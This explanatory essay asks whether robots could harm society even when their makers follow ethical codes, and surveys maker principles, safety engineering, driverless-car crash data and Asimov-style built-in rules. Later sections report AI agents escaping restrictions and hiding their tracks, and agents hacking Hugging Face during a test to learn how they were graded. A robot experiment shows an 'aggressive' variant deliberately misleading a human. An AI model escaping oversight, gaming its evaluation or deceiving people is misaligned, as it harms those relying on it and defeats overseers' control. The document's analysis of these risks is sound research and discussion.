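# Could robots threaten society even if their makers follow ethical rules? The argument that intelligent machines are hard to control

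## What do ethical rules for robot makers ask, and what does control mean?

Robot ethics deals with how people ought to design, sell and use robots. Since 2009, engineers, research councils and professional societies have written codes for the field. Most of these codes place duties on people, treating robots as products for which their makers are responsible. An older line of thought holds that a capable enough machine could escape its builders' control, however conscientious they were. If that is right, robots could seriously harm society even if every maker followed a good code. Writers on the subject use "robot", "rule" and "control" in more than one sense, so judging the claim requires some care with these terms.

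### Robots, and where a rule can sit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered moving parts and a degree of autonomy, which travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy means doing the intended task based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, AI is entirely software, whereas robots are physical machines with sensors and with actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel, that exert force on the world. Self-driving cars are therefore robots. Very few robots have a human shape, and the typical factory robot uses no AI and follows a fixed script with no learning and almost no sensing. A robot, then, is any machine that senses its surroundings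 and acts on them physically, with or without AI, and its makers are the people who design, build or train it, as distinct from those who own or use it.

Rules about robots can apply to the makers, to the machines, or to the users and states that have them. A professional code applies to makers, who can follow it by working properly up to the day of sale and looking after the product afterwards. Engineers can also try to write rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, which order robots to avoid harming people, to obey them and to preserve themselves. These rules have to hold in every situation the robot meets, including those its makers never thought of. Legislatures can impose rules on users and states, as with firearms licences and limits on who may own weapons of war. Such laws cover misuse, which even the most careful maker may be unable to prevent.

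### The British principles and the laws of responsible robotics

The best-known maker rules came out of a retreat in September 2010, which two British public funders, the Arts and Humanities Research Council and its sister body for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC), held for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The principles went online in 2011, and the fourteen authors later published them formally, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*. In paraphrase:

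1. Nobody should design a robot only or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and run robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and makers should design them by processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are artefacts. Makers should not use a show of feeling or intention to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be plain.
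5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues address their principles to people because they regard robots as tools. They argue that Asimov's laws treat a robot as a person, when any law should apply to the humans who design and use robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of Boden's co-authors, later described the first three principles as corrections of Asimov in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She reasons that a robot cannot be a culprit, so the duty not to kill becomes a duty not to build tools for killing. The group feared that companies and governments would otherwise shift blame onto robots. Bryson compares the fifth principle to a number plate. Someone who finds an empty car smashed into their house can trace its owner, and they should be able to do the same with a robot.

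The exemption for national security was a compromise. Bryson recalls that most of those present had pacifist wishes, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group accepted that it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. Following the first principle therefore doesn't make a robot harmless, since a state's robot weapon can kill as designed without breaking it.

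A year before the retreat, two American engineers, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University, had proposed a shorter code, the three laws of responsible robotics. The roboticist Alan Winfield includes it in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018). The first law forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as one working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as suits their roles, so a hospital robot might defer to a nurse and ignore a hacker. The third requires that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly to others and that the first two laws still hold.

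Only the first of these laws names a human as its subject, but the other two also make demands on designers, since a robot cannot give itself autonomy or decide whose orders should count. Murphy and Woods wanted to move responsibility back to people. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) quotes Woods as calling the prevailing cultural view of robots "anti-people, pro-robot". Their reasoning is partly legal, because after an accident people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. It also rests on the idea that accountability means being able to explain one's decisions and facing the consequences when others reject the explanation. Their third law is unusual among rules for robot makers because it deals directly with the transfer of control, and it does not always favour the human. They allow that, where reaction times are very short, it may be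 right that a pilot cannot override software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits.

### What it means to follow the rules

The philosopher Vincent Müller broadly agrees with the British principles but objects to their form. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, argues that the principles mix duties people already have in law with ethical demands that go further. Readers may therefore mistake a legal obligation for advice. The second principle, for example, reads as though people had to obey the law only "as far as is practicable", when they must obey it fully. Restating the law also leaves little room in the code for demands beyond it. On weapons, Müller notes, the first principle more or less repeats the position in Europe, where states may hold weapons of war and private persons may get licences for some small firearms. The third principle also has a gap, because a robot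 that nobody sells, such as one built for research, is not a "product" in the legal sense, so much of product law does not apply to it.

Müller's complaint is relevant to any claim about makers who "follow ethical rules", because the phrase can mean at least three things: that makers obey the law and published codes, that they intend good outcomes, or that they use the best known safety methods. A firm can satisfy every regulator while caring only about profit. Well-meaning people can also be careless about permits. Murphy and Woods recall a Carnegie Mellon team that tried to cross the United States in a self-driving car in 1995 without all the permissions it needed, and had to stop in Kansas. Even a lawful, well-meaning and diligent maker can lack a safety method that works if the field has not found one.

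Critics and defenders of maker rules assume different degrees of compliance. Defenders who trust responsible engineering rely mainly on good methods, enforced by law, and little on good intentions. Critics of machine rules grant that makers obey the law and mean well, but doubt that anyone knows how to write the rules. People who worry about badly chosen goals grant the same, but doubt that anyone knows how to choose the goals. Those who argue that a machine might resist shutdown grant that makers have good intentions, obey the law and use good methods. The mathematical limits on proving safety also apply to makers who do all three, however diligent they are. People who think lasting control of a superintelligence (a machine far beyond the best human experts in nearly every field) is impossible concede still more, since they allow for methods not yet invented. Those who worry about many machines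 acting together grant that every maker complies fully. Test results need more caution, because a failure in a company's laboratory counts against careful makers only if the company was in fact careful.

### Control and societal threat

Control is the ability of people to foresee what a machine will do, to direct it, and to correct or stop it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. A passenger in a self-driving taxi directs it by naming a destination and can usually make it pull over, but has little idea how it will handle the next junction. A scripted factory arm is easy to predict, but a worker may not be able to reach the button in time to stop it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divides control more finely, by how far a machine interprets the orders it receives. Engineers also use the word for a part of the robot itself. ISO defines a robot's control system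 as the hardware and software within it that monitor and govern its behaviour. That system can work without a fault while people have lost control, if it steers the robot somewhere nobody wanted and nobody can intervene.

Recent work on AI tends to define loss of control rather than control itself, and covers software as well as robots. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Under the definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), control is lost when an operator can no longer prevent or contain unwanted outcomes. Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, compared existing definitions and found that some require only a loss of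 reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear way to regain control. It proposes three grades instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The choice of definition determines what counts as evidence. For example, a delivery robot that ignores a stop command for ten seconds and then halts shows loss of control only under the weaker definitions.

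A societal threat is harm to very many people, or to the institutions through which people govern themselves. A software fault that makes one self-driving car kill a pedestrian is not a societal threat, but the same fault in every car of a national fleet on the same morning could be. A robot can also damage institutions without touching anyone. Bryson, whose principles treat robots as ordinary products, still considers the main threats of AI to be the power it gives governments and corporations and the loss of privacy and liberty. A household robot, for example, hears conversations and observes schedules, and may send this information to a server that outsiders can hack.

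### The argument in steps

With these terms fixed, the argument that good makers are not enough runs as follows.

1. Maker rules govern the conduct and intentions of makers.
2. What a robot does in use also depends on the machine itself, its surroundings, its users and the other machines around it.
3. So a maker can keep every rule and still release a robot that does something harmful which nobody intended.
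4. People can reliably prevent or limit such harm only if they have control of the robot.
5. Keeping maker rules does not ensure control when the robot is very capable, or when many robots act together.
6. Some harm from robots outside human control could be large enough to threaten society.
7. Therefore compliant makers do not guarantee safe outcomes for society.

Few would dispute the second premise. Boden and colleagues write that robots may learn and adapt, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee. The first premise is less straightforward, because it depends on what counts as following the rules. Their third principle requires processes that "assure" safety. If a process complies only when the robot turns out safe, then compliant makers guarantee safe robots by definition. That definition would settle the question, but it would make the rule useless to designers,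 who have to know before release whether their process is good enough. In practice, makers can only follow the tests and standards that exist. Boden and colleagues were optimistic about these. They write that existing rules and processes "guarantee" that household appliances and toys are safe to buy, and that robotics should adopt similar ones. The fifth premise is that this guarantee does not carry over to very capable machines, and most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

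The conclusion is modest, since "not guaranteed" is much weaker than "likely to fail". Nobody can guarantee a bridge or a vaccine either, and people sensibly use both. If all makers complied, the conclusion would be true whether disaster came once in ten thousand years or every other year. Logic alone can't establish how probable the failures are or how bad they would be, so anyone who wants to argue from the seventh step to alarm or a policy has to add estimates of both.

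### An old worry

The fear is older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a future novelist then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch. Butler proposed that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, and that people would eventually be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. In the letter, this happens without a wicked inventor or a revolt, because people improve their machines for their own benefit and gradually become unable to do without them. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and argued that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

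Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in January 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Jordan recounts in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that the play's artificial workers rise up and displace their makers, and that Čapek told a London paper that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands". The play is less relevant to this question than Butler's letter because the robots' makers are not models of ethical conduct. The older Rossum wants to prove God unnecessary, and the younger wants to run a production line.

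The British statistician I. J. Good treated this worry as a design problem. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected machines that could design better machines, and thought it would be important to give them the aim of serving people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a related warning about machines' purposes in 1960. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined robots that took orders from people but whose "brains" were large central machines in constant contact with the robots' bodies. In that arrangement, the aims of the central machine matter more than the behavior of any one robot.

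Good's most famous passage followed in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not arguing against building one. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes the passage, which describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat remarks in Gizmodo that people who repeat the line almost always drop the proviso. Yet the difficulty lies in the proviso, because it makes safety depend on the machine's docility and leaves the machine to supply the method of control.

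The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later criticized Good for not following the idea to its conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which The Decoder reprints, Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. When Boden and colleagues call robots "simply tools", they are writing about the robots of 2010, while Vinge is writing about a machine that outthinks everyone. Bryson says explicitly that the principles offer advice for fitting robots into existing law and are not meant to determine what is possible.

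## Why might responsible makers and ordinary safety engineering be enough?

Many engineers doubt that a robot must escape control just because it is very capable. They argue that robots need the same treatment as airliners and chemical plants, which can kill hundreds of people at once. Societies made those acceptably safe through standards, testing, liability and recalls, without any theory of machine goals.

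### Robots as ordinary products

Bryson argues that manufacturers should be responsible for a robot exactly as they would be for a car or a power tool. If the robot is a car or a power tool, it should be safer than the conventional kind. Existing law should then be adequate for both buyers and manufacturers. A firm that has to compensate injured people, recall faulty products and defend its tests in court has a financial reason to find defects early. Bryson allows for exceptions, such as irresponsibly built robots, but their makers are breaking the rules.

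Bryson also recalls that the British funders feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to draw attention to the safety of robots. The principles were partly meant to reassure people, so their confident tone is weak evidence that robots are safe.

The roboticist Alan Winfield argued at a British Academy debate that the field needs "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering", as he recounts in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017). He said ethical principles should lead to standards, which regulators should enforce. His model was passenger aviation, which people trust because it combines strict regulation with open investigation of accidents. He wanted a similar regulator for driverless cars, with its own accident investigators. He was also leading work on a standard under which it should always be possible to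 find out why a robot made a particular decision. Without this, investigators would have little evidence to explain a crash.

### How engineers make a robot safe

Safety engineering starts with a hazard analysis. For a factory arm, engineers list the ways it could hurt someone during installation, normal use, cleaning, repair and foreseeable misuse. It might crush a hand against a table or throw a heavy part. They rate each hazard by how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed and how easily those people could get out of the way. Where they can, the engineers remove the hazard by changing the design, for instance by using a weaker motor. Otherwise they add guards or sensors. Warnings and training come last, because people forget them. The engineers then rate the hazards again and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

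ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and its current edition dates from 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation and use, since the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots. The British standard BS 8611, published in April 2016 and revised in 2023, extends hazard analysis to ethical harms. Bryson notes that the hazards it covers include deception and the tendency to treat robots as human.

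Where people and robots share a space, engineers can limit force or keep the two apart. With force limits, they cap the robot's power and speed so that a collision stays below the level that would injure the part of the body it might hit. To keep them apart, they use sensors that trigger a stop before a person can reach the moving arm. A simplified version of the distance they need is:

distance = v<sub>h</sub>(t<sub>r</sub> + t<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>r</sub> + b + margin

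Here v<sub>h</sub> is the person's walking speed, v<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed, t<sub>r</sub> the time the system takes to react, t<sub>s</sub> the time the robot takes to stop, and b its braking distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops 0.3 seconds later after travelling another 0.15 metres. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25, so the system has to start reacting while they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

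The formula does not depend on the robot's goals. If the safety circuit is separate from the software that plans the robot's movements, the limit holds however intelligent or flawed that software is. This is probably the best reason to think that ordinary engineering can keep capable machines safe. Such a limit works less well for robots that need speed or force to be useful, such as self-driving cars.

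Safe stops are similarly limited, because stopping doesn't make every robot safe. Engineers duplicate the stop circuit so that one broken part can't disable it, and a factory arm is nearly always safe once it stops moving. But a car that stops in the fast lane is dangerous, and so is a drone that cuts its motors in flight. Designers have to choose another safe state for these machines, such as being parked on the hard shoulder or on the ground at a landing site, and the robot has to be working well enough to get there.

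Before selling a machine in the European Union, the maker must document its risk assessment and declare that the machine meets the legal requirements. An independent body must also examine some types of machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. As adopted, it requires independent assessment when a machine's safety functions rely on machine learning that can change its own behaviour.

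Makers and regulators also learn from machines already in use. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. A maker can often repair a networked robot with a software update, although a bad update can spread as quickly as a good one.

### The driverless car record

Driverless taxis provide the best large-scale evidence for this view. They are heavy, fast robots that use AI around people who never agreed to take part. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers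 would have had 58. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

These are Waymo's own figures, but the underlying crash reports are public and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, which left 736 crashes from several companies. They kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people. For injury crashes alone, the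 reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The two studies differ more from city to city:

| City | Injury crashes (Waymo) | All crashes people would report (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The columns count different kinds of crash over different periods, and IIHS had little data from Austin. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and to include an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The San Francisco figures show how much such choices can affect the size of the benefit, but there is little doubt that there is one.

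Both studies compare the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, and the company cannot yet adjust its comparison for the time of day. The cars have also driven too few miles for a precise comparison of deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three at the national rate.

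Waymo also voluntarily reports its mileage, which other operators do not. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without mileage figures it could not calculate either company's crash rate. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Good safety engineering depends on that kind of monitoring, which most of the industry does not have yet.

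Even so, the record is strong evidence against the idea that robots run by AI are bound to be more dangerous than people. But it covers a limited task in selected cities and measures fairly frequent crashes that mostly happen one at a time, so it provides much less evidence about rare failures that affect many cars at once.

### Extending the case to advanced AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI's effects will be minor.

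Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to advance slowly in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time for institutions to adapt. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to beat any human at chess. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and gather better data. But that took more than two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing.

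Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would rather limit the power. Their example is a nuclear reactor, where narrow automatic tools make the split-second adjustments and people run the plant as a whole. They say that people who fear superintelligence concentrate on giving it the right aims because they assume nobody can stop a very capable system from gaining power.

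In September 2025 they restated the thesis in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on an AI system are, and should be, outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. The separate stop circuit on a factory arm is one such limit. They added that control without alignment (a match between a machine's aims and what people want) "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of their theses, including that control without alignment is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

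### When the task is hard to define

The philosopher Paula Boddington raised a different problem with the British principles, one that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Boddington (2017) argues in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that what counts as safe depends on what task the robot is doing, which even the people involved may not fully know in a complicated setting. For example, a hospital robot might help elderly patients drink without ever spilling, scalding anyone or giving too much. The better it does this job, the more harm results, because better-hydrated patients need the toilet more often. Some fall while getting out of bed. Others wet the bed, so staff fit catheters, and some of those patients become permanently incontinent.

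A care assistant bringing a drink can also see how someone is doing, so might have noticed the problem. Boddington points out that junior staff often do this sort of work and managers may not know it happens. When a robot takes over, the responsibility passes to someone else or disappears. A lapse that would once have counted as carelessness may come to look like an equipment fault. It may therefore be unrealistic to name one person as responsible for the robot, as the British principles require.

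Boddington accepts safety engineering, and asks for careful testing on real wards and closer work between makers and users. But the criticism is more serious for more general robots. A team can spend months studying the one purpose of a drinks robot, but a household robot that accepts any spoken request has no fixed list of tasks, so its makers can't list every hazard.

Safety engineers have a partial answer, because they no longer look only for parts that might break. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system, including the people in it. For each action, they ask what would happen if it were done too early, too late, for too long or not at all. On Boddington's ward, this could reveal the danger of serving drinks when nobody is free to help patients to the toilet. The 2025 paper *STAMP/STPA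 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies the method to AI, covering both sudden escapes and a slow loss of human influence. But analysts still have to know which losses to look for, and with a general-purpose robot the map changes with every new request.

Makers can also restrict the task. Waymo's cars drive themselves only under certain conditions, and no company yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere. A responsible maker of household robots could likewise approve a short list of chores and block the rest. But customers would then have much less reason to buy a general-purpose robot, so competition would push makers to lengthen the list.

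The aviation model also requires that people survive their mistakes and can correct them. After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage, find the cause and change the other aircraft. The model fails if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, or if a machine hides the fault or resists repair. Defenders reply that small failures will come first and serve as warnings. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points to recent cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their restrictions. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public found out while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. These cases are evidence for the defenders, but they can't include any agent that hid its tracks well enough to escape notice.

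### What has changed since 2017

In the 2017 debate Winfield called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy", suitable for a conversation in the pub. He had already seen a newspaper exaggerate the danger from robots. In 2009 he told a journalist that a planned meeting on robot ethics was a dull story about scientists behaving responsibly, and the newspaper then reported that scientists feared a revolt of killer robots. He thought the AI worth worrying about was the "rather unintelligent" kind that decided loan applications, drove cars and controlled central heating.

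That no longer describes AI well. Narayanan (2026) said in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. The same summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. These agents had no bodies, and nobody has shown that they were superintelligent, but software does now escape its makers' control.

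Some writers still talk about superintelligence as Winfield did. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build such a machine and that larger language models will not be nearly enough, but he also warns in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that trying to build one could do damage. Dan Williams, who writes on the limits of AI scepticism, thinks outright dismissal is a mistake. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect seriously.

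The hacking incidents led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise their position. They had argued that the risks of AI come from deployment, but these agents caused trouble while their developers were still testing them. They now say they paid too little attention to this stage and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents "is not a solved problem", though it had not seemed particularly hard to them a year earlier.

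They remain cautiously optimistic, provided that companies invest in control and adopt better internal rules. They also want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which suggests that existing law may be less adequate than Bryson expected. In July, Narayanan added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it".

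## Can rules written into a robot keep it safe?

Force limits and separate stop circuits suit a factory arm, where the main danger is that the arm will hit someone. A household robot that accepts any spoken request could do harm while moving gently and touching nobody, for example by pouring bleach into a drinking glass. To prevent this, the robot needs a way to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and the most obvious way is to write rules into it.

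### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov first set out all three explicitly in "Runaround", a story published in March 1942, in which two men nearly die because their robot follows the laws.

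The men are at a mining station on Mercury, and their life support will fail without selenium. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, but something near the pool is dangerous to robots. The men gave the order casually, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the third law because the robot was so expensive. Speedy approaches until the danger outweighs the order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up running in circles. In a simple model, the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength *a*, and the danger pushes it back with strength *b*/*r* at a distance *r* from the pool. The two cancel at *r* = *b*/*a*, where the robot circles. When the men put down a chemical that could destroy Speedy, the robot settles into a different path. One of the men finally walks out into the deadly heat so that the first law overrides everything else, and this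 breaks the deadlock.

Speedy follows the laws as its makers intended. Although the laws are worded as a ranking, in which an order always overrides self-preservation, its makers built them as forces of adjustable strength, so a weak order can exactly balance a strong threat. A strict ranking would have prevented the deadlock but sent Speedy straight into the danger, where it might have been destroyed before it could bring anything back.

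Many of Asimov's other stories are about what the words in the laws mean. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993) treated the stories as tests of an engineering design and found that "harm" and "human" both cause problems. One robot can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In a later novel, robots realise that their designers could define "human" as narrowly as they liked. A robot with a narrow enough definition could kill everyone outside it without breaking the first law.

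Even with clear terms, the rules can conflict. Two people may give a robot opposite orders, and the second law provides no way to choose between them. The first law can also conflict with itself, because it forbids both causing harm and allowing it. A surgical robot would have to cut a patient to save them. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Clarke argues that a useful robot must judge how far it may bend the laws, which provide no method for doing so. The laws can also give a clear but bad answer. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on ethics for machines, give an example from Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). Bullies order a robot to take itself apart. It has to obey, and it can't defend itself without hurting them.

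The first law also requires foresight, since a robot can't prevent harm that it doesn't expect. Robots can predict harm in a very simple environment. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that simulates each available action before choosing one. It normally avoids collisions, but if it predicts that a person is about to fall into a hole, it may bump into them to stop them. That hole is a few steps away and the robot knows about it, but the harm from Boddington's drinks robot came hours later, when patients needed the toilet. To obey the first law, the drinks robot would have needed to know how many staff were on the ward that night.

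### Turning "do no harm" into something a program can check

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni try to make part of the first law precise. They begin with two machines that carry out their orders badly. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents. Both achieve their goals, but they lack instructions about what to leave alone.

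Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They added two kinds of condition. The first, "don't disturb", protects a condition C throughout the plan:

if C holds for an object at the start, it must still hold for that object after every action.

In their example, C is that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The planner may then delete only files that have a backup. The condition covers only changes that the agent makes. If someone has already left a gas tap open when the robot gets its order, a "don't disturb" rule about gas taps doesn't oblige the robot to close it. This limit also means that such rules can never contradict one another, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary rules state what must be true, and no program can check every possible set of them for contradictions.

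The second kind, "restore", lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up:

if C holds for an object at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

An agent might, for example, unpack compressed files to search them and then have to compress them again. Weld and Etzioni ranked these conditions relative to the user's command. "Don't disturb" overrides the command, so the agent must refuse if it can't find a safe plan. The command overrides "restore", because people usually want the job done even if it leaves some mess.

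Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each protected condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four options. It can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. It can prevent the circumstances that produce the effect, if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances. It can make the effect harmless, such as by copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise, it must reject the action and look for another. Each check is quick, and the time it takes grows only with the number of effects and the length of the condition.

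The resulting guarantee holds only if the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, nobody else changes anything, and every action has exactly the predicted effect. All three assumptions fail in a kitchen with a toddler. The planner also protects only the conditions that someone has written down, so whoever writes them still has the difficult task of defining "harm."

Weld and Etzioni were open about these gaps, and called their paper "a call to arms". They had no good way to limit the resources an agent uses up, beyond comparing every possible plan. They also considered requiring the agent to prevent harm by other people, as the second half of Asimov's first law does, but expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent that didn't know what a person was doing might tidy away things still in use, or spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

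Strict conditions can't handle trade-offs either. A robot with an absolute rule against breaking windows couldn't break one to free a child from a burning room. The Andersons, writing in Scientific American, describe a robot that weighs its duties against each other. When it reminds patients to take medicine, it considers the benefit of the drug, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to refuse. The Andersons' program used cases that people had already judged to derive the principle that the robot should challenge a refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. They programmed this principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot. But a supervisor, typically a doctor, still did most of the predicting, by first entering how much harm a missed dose could cause and how soon.

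### The Ethical Layer

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield built robots that make their own predictions. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), they programmed Asimov's laws into a Nao robot as penalties, with the largest for breaking the first law and the smallest for the third. In another experiment, they examined what else a robot could do with the same abilities. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they imagine a robot that helps its owner at a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. The robot can see the ball and points to the correct cup.

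They staged a version of this with two Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. A red robot played the human and set off towards one of the buttons without information about which was correct. A blue robot had that information and acted as the assistant. Overhead cameras tracked both robots.

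The blue robot had an Ethical Layer, a program that supervises the robot's ordinary controls. About once a second, it went through three stages:

1. **Generate.** It listed five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button.
2. **Predict.** It worked out which button the red robot was heading for, and simulated where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the red robot would go wherever the blue one pointed, and that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
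3. **Evaluate.** It scored each predicted outcome, and enforced the best action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The scoring used each robot's predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the incorrect button:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

A robot that ended on the incorrect button scored about 0.08, and one that ended a metre away scored more than 0.99. The layer calculated these scores for the "human" (q<sub>h</sub>) and for the blue robot itself (q<sub>e</sub>). A single line of code then set the overall score q. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line between experiments, and ran each situation three times.

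| Version | Overall score | "Human" heads for the correct button | "Human" heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = q<sub>h</sub> | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the "human" switches |
| Competitive | q = q<sub>e</sub> | Goes to the correct button and blocks the way | Goes to the correct button and ignores the "human" |
| Aggressive | q = −q<sub>h</sub> | Points to the incorrect button, and the "human" switches | Does nothing |

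The aggressive robot uses everything it can predict about the "human" to make that player lose, though it gains nothing by doing so. Without those predictions, a robot could still block someone's path by accident, but it couldn't mislead them so reliably. As a robot gets better at foreseeing what helps people, it also gets better at foreseeing what hurts them.

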